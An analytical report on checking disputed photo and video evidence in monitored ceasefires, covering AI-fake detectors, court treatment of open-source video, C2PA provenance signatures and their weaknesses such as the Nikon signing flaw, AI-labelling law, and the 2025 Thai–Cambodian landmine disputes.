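How often a detector's flags are correct depends on the share of clips that are fake, which is unknown for monitored ceasefires. If half the clips were fake, the same detector would be right about 95 per cent of those it flagged. The share is probably higher among clips that there is a specific reason to doubt, such as one in which a soldier vanishes between frames, so it makes sense to run a detector late in the inquiry, on a few suspicious clips, rather than on everything that arrives.

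A detector that never flagged authentic material would avoid this problem. The four AI models that Tan and colleagues tested misclassified none of the 200 authentic photographs, but on average they caught only 5.9 per cent of the fakes from the hardest generator. With a sample of 200, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. At those rates, the 10,000 clips would produce about 150 false alarms and six correct ones. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so using all four adds little.

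### What courts accept

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022) is the standard guide to the whole procedure. OHCHR, the United Nations human rights office, wrote it with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, for fact-finding missions as well as courts. It covers how to collect, analyse and preserve online material, and how to protect the people who do this work. OHCHR warns that if investigators collect or preserve material by unsound methods, nobody can rely on it to establish the facts of a case. The protocol does not bind a monitoring mission, but the parties to a ceasefire could agree to use it.

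Minogue and colleagues organised a mock hearing in 2021 to find out whether an English criminal court would accept a video that open-source investigators had verified. The video, which was real, showed people in Sana'a, Yemen's capital, trying to free someone from rubble when a second bomb fell during a Saudi-led coalition airstrike on 7 May 2018. The defendant, a fictional Saudi pilot, admitted flying the mission but said the bombs fell at 7 a.m., when no civilians were there, and called the video sophisticated propaganda.

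The defence could attack the video because nobody knew who had filmed it, it consisted of two segments joined together, and Twitter had stripped out the metadata. The prosecution's analyst matched the street to a map and used light and shadows to check the time of the attack, which the prosecution put at about 10.30 a.m. Judge Joanna Korner, who now sits on the International Criminal Court (ICC), accepted open-source analysis as a field of expertise and admitted the video. She relied on the analyst's findings and on evidence from outside the clip, including other tweets, a doctor's account of the casualties and the pilot's admission. But she excluded what people shouted in the video, because the risk of prejudicing the jury outweighed its value as proof.

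One of Korner's reasons was that the video appeared within hours of the attack, which she thought too soon for anyone to have altered it in a sophisticated way. In 2026 Shykula and colleagues needed between three and 33 minutes to generate a five-second clip with freely available models. At the fastest rate, generating the 28 clips needed to match the Yemen video's length of two minutes and 20 seconds would take less than an hour and a half. Making the clips consistent with one another would be harder, but quick publication is now weak evidence of authenticity.

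For *New evidence, new challenges*, McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen (2026) interviewed 11 sitting ICC judges and one who had recently retired. Most did not think that AI fundamentally threatened the use of phone videos in trials. They expected lawyers to challenge the other side's fakes and not to knowingly submit their own, and they did not expect an unsupported claim that a video was fake to succeed. The judges disagreed about the burden of proof. One wanted the party relying on a video to prove it authentic, while another thought it wasteful to require proof for videos that nobody disputes.

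This confidence warrants some caution because the interviews ended in March 2025, before convincing AI video became common. The interviewers also reassured one judge that a very convincing fake of the relevant kind would be rather difficult to make.

The judges' view fits what courts have done. In a 2022 decision in a case that Ukraine and the Netherlands brought against Russia, the European Court of Human Rights rejected an objection to a photograph because Russia had pointed only to "potential" fakery. In the ICC's 2024 judgment against Al Hassan, over crimes in Mali, the defence challenged videos that nobody had formally authenticated. The court found them reliable because a witness and a geolocation expert had identified the same places, another expert had examined the files' metadata, and authenticated videos showed similar scenes. Unlike these courts, a joint commission that decides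 by consensus cannot rule against a party that objects.

### Who fired

Hausknecht, whose research McDermott and colleagues summarise, found that defendants in national trials for international crimes challenge a video's authenticity much less often than its relevance or what it shows about their guilt. This makes sense as a tactic because open-source methods are weakest at establishing who was responsible. One ICC judge described footage that clearly shows a man being flogged in the market at Timbuktu, but not who is flogging him. The court has also held that Facebook messages do not count against an account's owner without proof that the owner sent them.

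Minogue and colleagues faced the same limit when they designed their hearing. The Yemen video would not necessarily have linked any party to the airstrike, let alone a particular pilot, so they wrote a confession into the case. The prosecution used the video only to prove when the attack happened, what state the street was in, that civilians were present and that the sky was clear. This helped get the video admitted, because the prosecution could concede, without weakening its case, that parts of the video might have been cut.

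Open-source investigators sometimes establish who was responsible. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm from military action, and Sky News geolocated hundreds of videos that people in Gaza had posted of airstrikes in 2023, then tried to match them to strike footage that the Israeli military had published on X. Bellingcat traced the missile launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014 to a Russian brigade, largely because people had filmed and photographed it on the road. Both cases come from open fighting and needed a second set of images, either from the attacker or from people who had seen the weapon. An army that breaks a ceasefire has good reason to keep its footage private, and a mortar crew may fire without anyone else seeing it.

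## What can provenance records prove about an image or video?

A provenance record is cryptographically signed information about how, when and with what device or software somebody made and changed a file. It can start at the moment of filming, whereas the hash of a downloaded clip doesn't show the clip's earlier history. Gazis and colleagues write that provenance records show where a file came from rather than whether a picture looks fake.

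The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, publishes the main open standard for provenance records, which it calls Content Credentials. Nobody seems to have used one to settle an alleged ceasefire violation. The practical evidence on provenance records comes from peacetime tests of cameras and social media platforms, and from court cases about open warfare and an armed group's atrocities.

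### How a camera signs a picture

C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification sets out the procedure. Suppose the farmer in the invented buffer zone had photographed the explosion with a camera that supports the specification.

1. The camera computes a hash of the picture, usually with an algorithm called SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a number of 256 binary digits. It leaves out the part of the file where the record will go, because a file cannot contain a hash of its own finished self.
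2. It writes a set of statements called assertions. One holds the hash, and others may give the camera model, the time and the fact that this is a new photograph.
3. It lists the assertions in a "claim", with a separate hash for each.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it.
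5. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to the named signer.
6. If the camera is online, it obtains a timestamp from an outside service, which certifies that the signature existed at a certain moment.

The camera then embeds all of this in the picture file. Checking software confirms that the certificate leads back to an authority on the software's trust list, that the signature matches the claim, and that the timestamp falls within the certificate's validity period. A record without a timestamp stops being valid when the certificate expires. The software can also check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. It recomputes the hash of each assertion and of the picture, and compares them with the stored values.

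### What one changed pixel does

In the usual computer encoding, the words "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single binary digit, but their SHA-256 hashes begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

If someone darkens one pixel in the farmer's photograph, its hash no longer matches the one in the record, and the check fails. The forger could replace the stored hash, but the assertion containing it would then no longer match its own hash in the claim. Correcting the claim would break the signature, and signing again as the camera requires the camera's private key. The forger could sign with a different key and produce a consistent record, but it would name another signer. Checking software would report that signer as untrusted unless the certificate led back to an authority on the software's list.

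Harmless changes also break the record. Cropping a picture or compressing it for a messaging app alters the file, just as adding a howitzer does, so a failed check shows only that something changed. Editing software that supports the standard avoids the problem by adding a second signed record, which lists the edits and refers to the first. C2PA's introduction to the standard explains that if someone crops the picture in a program without that support and then opens it in one that has it, the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop.

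### What a valid record leaves open

A valid record proves that someone or something with access to a particular key signed the file, and that nobody has changed the signed content since. The signer is usually not the person who took the picture. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024), a specification from a working group on creators' identities, notes that the signature comes from the vendor of the camera or software, and describes an extension that lets a named person add proof of identity.

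C2PA acknowledges that a record cannot, on its own, prove that a picture is truthful. Even if the farmer's picture had a valid record, the southern army could still raise objections to it.

| Objection | What a valid record contributes |
|---|---|
| AI generated the picture | Strong evidence against this, unless someone deceived or compromised the camera |
| It dates from February | The latest possible date, if there is a trusted timestamp |
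| It shows another valley | Coordinates, if the camera recorded them and its satellite positioning was accurate |
| The explosion was an old landmine | Nothing |
| The north fired the shell | Nothing |
| The agreement permitted the shot | Nothing |

The timestamp can prove only that a picture existed by a certain time. If an outside service stamped the signature on 20 February, the picture cannot show a shell that landed on 9 March. A stamp from 9 March is weaker evidence for the north, because it would also fit an older picture that somebody signed late. The camera's own clock may give the time of capture, but its owner can set the clock. A camera without a mobile signal cannot obtain a timestamp, but the standard lets software add one afterwards, possibly hours or days later.

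A timestamp can be useful even if it shows only the latest date a video could have been made. Investigators could not date the drone video of the strike on Starohnativka firmly enough to tell whether it was filmed before Russia's full-scale invasion. A trusted timestamp of 22 February 2022 would have proved that it was.

A valid record also cannot show whether someone staged the scene. If a soldier waves a flag in a village for ten seconds and then retreats, the footage can have a valid record even if it is used to falsely claim that his side holds the village. Somebody could also point a signing camera at a screen playing an AI-generated video, and the camera would sign the recording like any other.

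### The Nikon case

Weaknesses in the camera can be more serious. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let one of its professional cameras, the Z6 III, sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Eight days later the company confirmed a flaw in it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack used the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture, to make it sign an image it had not taken.

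Horshack used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it into Nikon's file format and passed it through that mode. The camera signed an exact digital copy of the image. Horshack didn't need to steal a private key or break the cryptography, because the camera produced a genuine signature for a picture it had described falsely.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate issued for it. But cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's cloud service. Common checking tools also continued to accept Horshack's pictures because, by default, they did not check for revoked certificates. When Horshack turned that check on, the pictures failed. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking websites still accepted the falsified images.

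The C2PA specification makes the online lookup of a certificate's status optional because the query can reveal to an observer which file somebody is examining. This matters if the file is a witness's video. Alternatively, the camera can fetch proof of that status when it signs the file and store it there, but a camera without a signal cannot do this.

The recall also affected honest photographers, because Nikon told its customers that the records on their pictures from those weeks could no longer serve as proof of provenance. In a ceasefire dispute, a spokesman could cite such a recall to dismiss an authentic photograph. Under the specification, earlier signatures still count only if the issuer revokes the certificate from a certain date and the signatures have trusted timestamps before that date. This protects pictures taken before a camera was stolen, but not pictures from a camera that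 was faulty from the day it began signing.

### Why most footage has no record

Social media sites that don't support the C2PA standard routinely remove or corrupt a picture's provenance record when they resize or recompress an upload, according to C2PA's guidance for developers. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online repository. A viewer can find the copy through an invisible watermark in the picture or through a fingerprint, a short description of the picture's content that changes little when the picture is resized.

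C2PA gives an example similar to the old footage with new captions that circulates during wars. A citizen journalist films civil unrest and stores the video's provenance record in a repository. Years later, someone else replaces the video's record with a new one and presents the video as recent. A news producer who searches the repository finds the original record with its earlier timestamp. This method works only if the device used for filming made a record and the person filming agreed to store it.

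Platforms have also been poor at using the records they receive. They have mostly used them to label AI-generated content, which is easier to test than records from cameras. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. In a later round of more than 200 posts, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight platforms, and only YouTube disclosed its origin, in a description that viewers had to open.

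Part of the failure comes from platforms reading different metadata formats. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, reports that Instagram appeared to read an older kind of photo metadata but not C2PA records, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Only Pinterest seemed to read both.

Relatively few devices make provenance records. In May 2026 Canon (2026) began to offer news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa a system that issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and checks a picture's history. It works with two professional cameras, the EOS R1 and the R5 Mark II. Sony and Leica also make cameras that can sign pictures, and Google makes Pixel phones that can. A villager near a front line probably has a different phone, and even if it made a record, posting the picture would probably remove it.

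It is therefore a mistake to treat unsigned footage as false. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and warns against judging a file on that basis alone. By Bayes' rule, a missing record counts more heavily against a clip when more authentic clips have records. Suppose that 2 per cent of authentic clips from a war zone have a valid record and no fakes do. An observer who starts with even odds that a clip is authentic should lower that probability only from 50 to 49.5 per cent if it has no record. If 90 per cent of authentic clips had records, the probability would fall to 9 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is hypothetical because nobody seems to have measured the real share, but it is probably closer to the truth than 90 per cent.

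A spokesman could still try to dismiss a farmer's video because it has no signature, which would sound like a technical objection to people who don't know how few phones sign anything. The argument would be good only where signing is the rule, for instance if both armies had agreed to submit footage from registered cameras and one sent an unsigned clip.

### Watermarks, JPEG Trust and labelling law

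An invisible watermark is a pattern in the picture or sound itself that software can detect but people cannot see or hear. AI companies can add one to what their models generate. A C2PA signature breaks at the slightest change and is easy to remove. A watermark is designed to survive resizing and compression, which makes it more durable but also means it cannot show that a picture is unaltered.

An AI company's watermark is good evidence that its model made or edited the picture, but a missing watermark proves little, since a forger may have used a model that adds none or may have removed it. C2PA warns that people may transfer a watermark from one file to another, so an army could in principle discredit a genuine photograph of a shelled house by copying an AI company's watermark onto it. C2PA suggests also storing a fingerprint of the original file, so that a checker can tell when a watermark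 does not belong to the picture.

JPEG Trust, an international standard (ISO/IEC 21617), is a framework for deciding how much to rely on an image, given its metadata, provenance records and watermarks. Its co-chair, Sabrina Caldwell, told the Australian university UNSW in an interview that the framework turns these details, or their absence, into indicators. Each organisation then judges the indicators against its own "trust profile". A photograph of a damaged car needs less scrutiny when someone sends it to their spouse than when they send it to an insurance company. A monitoring mission could accept an unsigned picture as a reason to send a patrol but require a signed original before publishing a finding. Unless the two armies agreed on a profile, each could apply its own to the same picture and reach a different result.

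Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), this applied from 2 August 2026 to systems new to the market, and older systems had until 2 December to comply. Since August, those who use AI professionally to make deepfakes have also had to label them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

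PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* summarises a voluntary code from June 2026 that explains how companies can comply. Slaughter and May note that the code encourages platforms to preserve marks in metadata. They also expect difficult questions about who is liable when someone removes a mark and spreads the unlabelled deepfake.

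The law will probably do more against careless sharing than against military deception. It could have helped the British MP who reposted an AI-generated image of the burials in Minab. A Russian infantry unit that fakes a flag-raising with freely available software has no reason to mark the result, and the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Witnesses

The details that make a record useful can endanger the person who took the image or video. Nikon's manual lists the camera, the date and time, and the photographer among the information its cameras can sign. If the farmer's file also contains coordinates, the army that fired the shell may learn which house the picture was taken from.

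C2PA's core standard does not require a record to identify a person. It also lets a human rights group remove details about the person who filmed and sign a new record that shows something was removed. The group cannot remove the hash of the picture or the list of edits. Removing details protects a witness only if the full version has not already circulated, so C2PA recommends that repositories let people withdraw their records or decide which ones the public can search.

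### Records that have reached a court

Some documenters use an Android app built for evidence by eyeWitness to Atrocities, a group founded in 2015 by the International Bar Association, a worldwide lawyers' organisation. The app works only with pictures and sound recorded inside it. It computes a hash of each file at capture and another on upload, and a match shows that the file did not change in between. The group encrypts the file, stores it with the legal publisher LexisNexis, and logs who opens it and when. These steps create a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it.

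An eyeWitness file is harder for outsiders to check than a C2PA record because they must rely on the group's server and log. But the log records which people handled the file, so the group can use it to answer an accusation that someone on its staff swapped the file. A C2PA record is less useful for this because it mainly covers software.

A court first admitted the app's footage in 2018, when a mobile military court at Kalehe, in eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, tried two members of the FDLR, a Rwandan armed group, for war crimes and crimes against humanity. The footage recorded a visit by lawyers to a mass grave. The court convicted both men. WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo* quotes a human rights coordinator who said the mood in court "switched dramatically" when the footage played. However, *Mass atrocities?*, a JusticeInfo article,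 notes that without the full written judgment nobody could tell how much the footage had contributed to the verdict.

In Ukraine, documenters had submitted more than 55,000 photographs, videos and sound recordings by May 2025, according to the International Bar Association's *Ukrainian court cases rely on footage captured with the IBA-founded eyeWitness*. Footage from the eyeWitness app supported four Ukrainian cases. In three, owners of commercial property in Kharkiv sought compensation for damage. In the fourth, a company challenged a tax decision because bombing had destroyed its office and financial records.

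The Congolese trial and the Ukrainian cases concerned wartime atrocities and destruction, not breaches of a monitored ceasefire. The pictures in these cases also had to prove relatively little. For example, a photograph of a ruined office can support a claim for compensation without showing which battery fired on it.

Lawyers who took part in the Congolese trial warn in Just Security, an online law journal, that an app cannot make up for poor documentation. A prosecutor needs pictures that are relevant to the elements of the crime, and the defence may ask for documents that explain how the software works. The lawyers also worry that a trial would be unfair if only one side had the equipment, or the expertise to question it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes a defence lawyer at The Hague who says cases built on phone evidence may involve 200,000 documents instead of the usual 20,000. A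 small rebel group facing a well-equipped army in a joint commission would have the same problem.

### A monitoring mission's own recordings

A mission's archive is a more valuable target than any single clip on social media, because both parties have agreed to let the mission observe them. Kemp sees a real risk that, in a future Ukrainian ceasefire, one party could hack into the mission's data or tamper with it to hide its own violations or discredit the other side. One protection Kemp proposes is "verified imagery", an idea from Hug that Kemp describes as a type of digital watermark. The others are chain-of-custody safeguards, AI, and blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers hold jointly so that no one can change it unnoticed.

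Kemp gives few details, and a watermark alone would not be enough. It could identify a picture on social media as the mission's, even after compression, but the mission would also need a signature to show that nobody had altered the picture, for example by adding a howitzer.

If the OSCE mission's cameras had signed their footage, the software that operators in Kyiv used to cut the clips could have added a record of each cut that referred to the original, and the mission could have kept the full recording for comparison. The C2PA standard allows separate hashes for successive parts of a long video, so a joint commission could check one part without receiving the whole night's footage. In January 2025, the US Department of Defense recommended that organisations prepare for provenance records and called it a misconception that they matter only to photojournalists, though it also described the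 field as nascent.

Signatures do not stop someone inside the mission from deleting a recording. A blockchain, which C2PA's records do not need, could help, but a simpler method would do much the same. Every evening the mission could send both armies, and perhaps a guarantor government, a list of the hashes of that day's recordings. The hashes would reveal nothing about the pictures, which matters to armies that fear monitoring will turn into spying. The hash of a clip altered later would not be on the list, and a deleted recording would leave a hash with no matching file.

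The mission would also have to protect its keys. Soldiers in the Donbas destroyed some of the OSCE's cameras, and someone who stole one might try to extract its private key or use it to sign staged scenes. With trusted timestamps, the mission could revoke a stolen camera's certificate from the hour the camera disappeared and keep the earlier footage valid. It could also issue each camera a new certificate every morning. A signature containing that day's certificate could not have been made before the certificate was issued, so the certificate would establish the earliest possible time of signing and the timestamp the latest.

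Provenance records may be most useful for material that the armies themselves submit. Kemp wants an information system in which both parties can enter material. Such a system would be vulnerable to forgeries like those that Russian units appear to have sent up their own chain of command. If the agreement required officers to submit original files from registered cameras, a fabricated clip would either lack a valid record or have one identifying the unit that held the camera.

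## How was disputed evidence handled on the Thai–Cambodian border?

Thailand and Cambodia fought twice in 2025, for five days in July and about three weeks in December, and a monitored ceasefire followed each round. During the truces, when the main disputes arose, the two governments disagreed about landmines, photographs, videos and, on one occasion, whether a group of monitors was genuine. Some fakes date from the fighting. Most of the record comes from the two governments and their national media, and the monitors seem to have published almost nothing.

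### The July fighting and a picture of poison gas

France first mapped the 817-kilometre border in 1907, when it ruled Cambodia, and the two countries still disagree about parts of it. Cambodia's civil wars left the area full of landmines. On 16 July 2025 a mine severed a Thai soldier's ankle, and Thailand said that Cambodian troops had laid it recently. Fighting broke out on 24 July and, according to the Reuters reporter Wongcha-um, killed at least 48 people and displaced about 300,000 before a truce took effect at midnight on 28 July.

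On the last day of fighting, the Cambodian government claimed that Thailand had used poison gas. Pich Chanmony, the wife of Prime Minister Hun Manet, then reposted several images on Facebook. For its article *Nationalist zeal & AI slop fueled the Thai-Cambodia conflict*, the newsletter Kouprey ran one of them through three AI-detection sites, which rated it more than 90 per cent likely to be AI-generated. Another was a Reuters photograph of the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Detection sites are weak evidence, but the Los Angeles photograph clearly did not show an attack in Southeast Asia. Thailand denied using chemical weapons. The false pictures discredited Cambodia's case but did not disprove the gas claim, which no independent body had verified when Kouprey wrote.

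Another early dispute, which did not involve a fake, was over Thai troops' detention of about 20 Cambodian soldiers around the start of the truce. Cambodia said they had come to talk, and that Thai soldiers had called them together for a group photograph and surrounded them. Thailand said the Cambodians had fired into Thai territory and then surrendered. Eighteen were still in Thai custody in December.

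### A team of observers on each side

Malaysia, which chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2025, undertook to coordinate observers for the truce. The Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Press Statement Extraordinary General Border Committee (GBC) Meeting* (2025) gives the details, which came on 7 August from the General Border Committee, a joint commission chaired by the two defence ministers. Until a full mission was ready, defence attachés from ASEAN embassies would serve as interim observers, with a separate team in each country. Each host country would choose whom to invite, in consultation with Malaysia, and neither team could cross the border.

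The team in Thailand had 14 members from eight countries. The Thai Public Relations Department's *Interim Observer Team Inspects Thai-Cambodian Border Areas to Get Firsthand Information* (2025) lists seven sites that the Thai armed forces took them to from 18 to 20 August. They saw cut barbed wire, captured mines, a hospital that Cambodian rockets had hit, and places where mines had injured Thai soldiers after the truce. Of these sites, only the camp for Cambodian prisoners concerned Thailand's own conduct. The observers were to report what they learned to their own armed forces. ADJ's *10-Man ASEAN Observer Team In Cambodia To Monitor Ceasefire* describes a smaller operation in Cambodia, where ten unarmed observers patrolled from two bases in four-wheel-drive vehicles.

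On 26 October the two prime ministers signed a declaration in Kuala Lumpur, witnessed by US President Donald Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. The text, published by the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Joint Declaration* (2025), provided for a permanent ASEAN Observer Team to succeed the interim observers. The team also worked as separate groups in Thailand and Cambodia. The Thai armed forces organised visits on the Thai side, and the Cambodian defence ministry organised them on the Cambodian side, later through a body called the Cambodian Liaison Group. The team briefed ASEAN's foreign ministers on 22 December, according to ASEAN (2025).

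The August terms and the October declaration also prohibited the parties from spreading false information. A disputed recording could therefore be evidence of a violation by either side. If Thailand had staged a video of Cambodian soldiers laying mines, publishing it would have broken the agreement. Neither text named anyone to decide which information was false.

### Old mines or new ones

Much of the dispute concerned the PMN-2, a Soviet-designed anti-personnel mine with a plastic casing. Thailand and Cambodia have both renounced such mines under the Ottawa Convention. The fullest independent inquiry was a Reuters investigation of October 2025, which The Star also published as *‘Landmines were freshly laid’*.

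The Thai military gave Reuters photographs and videos of what it said was demining work near two July blast sites. Reuters found that the metadata of seven images matched operations between 18 and 23 July described in two undated Thai military documents. Four independent landmine experts judged that the images showed freshly laid PMN-2 mines, but they could not tell who had laid them. One of them, Andrew Vian Smith, said that the casing of an old PMN-2 becomes brittle and dirt collects in the gaps around its rubber disc. In the pictures, the gaps were clean, so Smith thought the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most.

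Ly Thuch, first vice-president of Cambodia's mine action authority, answered that "environmental and disturbance factors can make long-buried items appear relatively fresh", mentioning erosion, flooding and shifting vegetation. The authority said that only an impartial third-party investigation could settle the matter, and that Cambodia's military had no stockpile of live anti-personnel mines. Smith replied that floodwater could not plausibly clean the mines and then bury them tidily again.

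The experts made the stronger case in this exchange, but the pictures they judged, the metadata and the documents all came from one party. The agreement among these materials makes it unlikely that the pictures were old ones with new captions, but it does not rule out somebody placing clean mines in front of a camera. Thailand responded to that suspicion by saying that it had never deployed the PMN-2. In the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summary of Press Briefing on the latest developments* (2025), officials said that Thailand had disposed of the type in 2019, in wording that implies its forces once kept some for training.

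The seven images also predate the fighting and the truce, so even if they prove that Cambodia laid new mines, they show a breach of the Ottawa Convention, not a ceasefire violation.

Mines continued to injure Thai soldiers after the truce, on 9 and 12 August. The Cambodian government's spokesperson, Pen Bona, says in Cambodia Daily's *Cambodia says landmine blast would not have happened* that Thai troops had entered Cambodian territory and stepped on mines from earlier wars. By this account, Thailand broke the August terms, which forbade patrols towards the other side's positions. The defence ministry's spokeswoman, Maly Socheata, added that no formal and transparent investigation had confirmed the facts.

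In *Thailand, Cambodia spar over landmine use*, Tita Sanglee, a researcher at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, described to Walker (2025) a further Cambodian argument that even if the mines were new, they lay on Cambodian soil, and Thai soldiers would have been safe had they stayed away. This argument would not help Cambodia under the Ottawa Convention, which forbids using such mines even on a state's own territory.

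### The phone from Phu Makua

On 19 August a Thai navy demining unit reported finding a Cambodian soldier's mobile phone near Phu Makua, in Thailand's Sisaket province. According to The Nation's *Thailand confirms Cambodian use of PMN-2 landmines, cites serious Ottawa Convention violation* (2025), the armed forces said the phone held pictures and videos of Cambodian soldiers with PMN-2 landmines. It also held a recording in Khmer that sounded like a demonstration of how to use them. The armed forces cited precise timestamps and location data in the files, but the newspaper's account gives neither dates nor coordinates.

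The Cambodian outlet Fresh News responded that Thailand had staged the footage. It suggested that Khmer speakers from the Thai province of Surin had put on Cambodian uniforms and used equipment available in Thai markets. A Thai Facebook page then posted a photograph of a Cambodian soldier who had once patrolled alongside Thai troops, and said the same man appeared in the mine video. The Nation's *Cambodian soldier in landmine planting video identified as same from joint patrols* (2025) treats the claim as proof. An investigator could test it by comparing the faces or asking Cambodia to produce the soldier, but no independent examiner seems to have done either.

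No Cambodian official appears to have called the mine videos AI-generated, although English-language coverage could easily have missed a remark in Khmer on social media. Fresh News alleged that the videos used actors and costumes. In November an unnamed Cambodian military expert said that phone images could easily be fabricated, without mentioning AI. A charge of staging is harder to refute than one of AI generation, because a staged scene is filmed with a real camera, which leaves forensic software nothing to detect. A better test would have been for an independent laboratory to check whether the files were consistent with the phone's other contents, such as its messages and network connection records. But Thailand held the phone, and the only outsider known to have inspected it was the head of the observer team in Thailand.

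### The blast of 10 November

On 10 November 2025 a mine maimed a Thai soldier on patrol in Sisaket province and injured others. Thailand suspended the October declaration and demanded an apology. The Cambodian foreign ministry said the mine was left over from past conflicts (The Star, *Cambodia denies laying new landmines at Thai border*, 2025).

The Thai army gave a more detailed account in The Nation's *Thai army confirms new landmine planted in Huai Ta Maria* (2025). It said its forces had taken full control of the area on 17 October, cleared mines and put up barbed wire. On 9 November they noticed that somebody had removed part of the wire, and the patrol that went to look the next morning set off the mine. The account implies that Cambodian soldiers had secretly entered the area and laid the mine during the truce. Thailand's takeover of the area may itself have breached the August terms,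 which had frozen both armies' deployments as they stood on 28 July.

On 13 November Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, said the ASEAN observers had reported that the mines were new. Bernama, Malaysia's state news agency, wrote in its English version that they were "unlikely to be new", and Thai and Cambodian outlets repeated the mistake. The Nation's *Army says AOT report confirms newly laid landmines* (2025) describes Bernama's correction, which came a few hours later.

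The Thai armed forces took observers to the site on 14 November, a day after the minister's remark. They showed the observers remains of the exploded mine and three more mines nearby, and introduced them to forensic experts and residents. The armed forces later said that the observers had gone to the site immediately after the blast. If so, the observers had already visited before 14 November. If not, their first assessment must have relied on material from Thailand.

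The observers faced a second disputed incident the same week. On 12 November, by Thailand's account, soldiers exchanged fire across the border near the Thai village of Ban Nong Ya Kaew. The shooting killed a Cambodian civilian. Each side said that the other had fired first, and Thailand said that its soldiers had fired warning shots in reply. AKP's *ASEAN Observers Assess Cambodian Civilians Displaced by Cross-Border Attack* (2025) reports that Cambodia's defence ministry took observers to meet displaced villagers. Thailand's armed forces showed observers bunkers that Cambodian fire had hit. The August terms prohibited "unprovoked firing", so a finding depended on who had shot first, and neither the bunkers nor the villagers' displacement could show that.

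### The finding as Thailand published it

The Thai government's *Announcement of the Royal Thai Armed Forces Headquarters, 24 Nov 2025* (2025) gives the military's account of the observers' findings on the mine. According to the announcement, the observer team in Thailand examined the disturbed soil, the burial traces and the pattern in which the mines lay, and concluded that the mines were new PMN-2s. The military said the team had checked every mine's position with a phone's satellite positioning and topographic maps, and found them all inside Thailand. It said the team's leader had also inspected a Cambodian soldier's phone, apparently the one from August, which held images of soldiers burying PMN-2s. The military called this concrete evidence that Cambodian forces had planted the mines.

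The Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release on the Findings of the ASEAN Observation Team* (2025), issued the same day, is more cautious. It repeats that the mines were new and inside Thailand, but it does not mention the phone or say that the observers held Cambodia responsible. The observers' own text does not seem to be public. Among sources outside Thailand, Mohamad Hasan's remark supports only the finding that the mines were new.

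Cambodia's objections were partly about procedure. *No ASEAN Report Confirms Mine Was Newly Planted, Cambodian Expert Says* (Sopheng, 2025) quotes an unnamed military expert as saying that observers in both countries must write such reports together, and that a report from the Thai side alone was therefore invalid. The October declaration contains no such rule, though the mission's separate terms of reference may. According to Bernama's corrected text, the observer teams "in Thailand and Cambodia" had both reported new mines. This would answer the objection if accurate, but it is unclear how a team in Cambodia could have examined the site.

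On 3 December, Cambodia's mine action authority denied that the country had planted any anti-personnel mines since joining the Ottawa Convention. In the same statement, published in AKP's *Cambodia Responds to Thai FM's Baseless Allegations in Nikkei Asia* (2025), it asked for neutral expertise and joint work, and accused Thailand of demining on its own. Its general denial did not address the observers' evidence about the soil or the phone.

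The five questions that an attribution has to answer give different results for the three main pieces of evidence.

| Question | Images from July | Phone footage | Blast of 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the record authentic? | Probably | Disputed, with no independent test of the files | Both sides accept that a mine exploded |
| Where and when? | 18–23 July, near the blast sites by Thailand's account | By 19 August, with no exact date reported | The site is known, but not when somebody laid the mine |
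| What does it show? | New PMN-2s | Soldiers handling PMN-2s | New PMN-2s nearby, according to Thailand and Malaysia's minister |
| Who did it? | Unknown | Cambodian soldiers, if it is genuine | Cambodia, according to Thailand only |
| Did the truce forbid it? | There was no truce yet | Depends on the date | Depends on the date and the wording |

The most serious gap in the case over the 10 November mine is the date it was laid. A "new" mine could be one that does not come from the civil wars or one laid after the truce of 28 July, and the armed forces' announcement supports only the first meaning. According to the announcement, the observers assessed that the mines were planted "during the latest round of clashes", which ended when the truce began. The phone does not show that the mine was laid during the truce either. The military says the phone's owner abandoned it while withdrawing from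 Phu Makua, and the navy had found it almost three months before the blast.

A PMN-2 explosion in the same area on 2 December, which hurt no one, makes the earlier date more plausible. Thairath's *Second Army Region Explains Explosion in Huai Tamaria Area* (2025) reports that the Thai army believed the mine was an old one from a minefield that Cambodian forces had laid while Thai troops were advancing. A mine from that field could also have caused the November blast. The missing barbed wire supports a later date, but the evidence that it was missing is the Thai army's own account.

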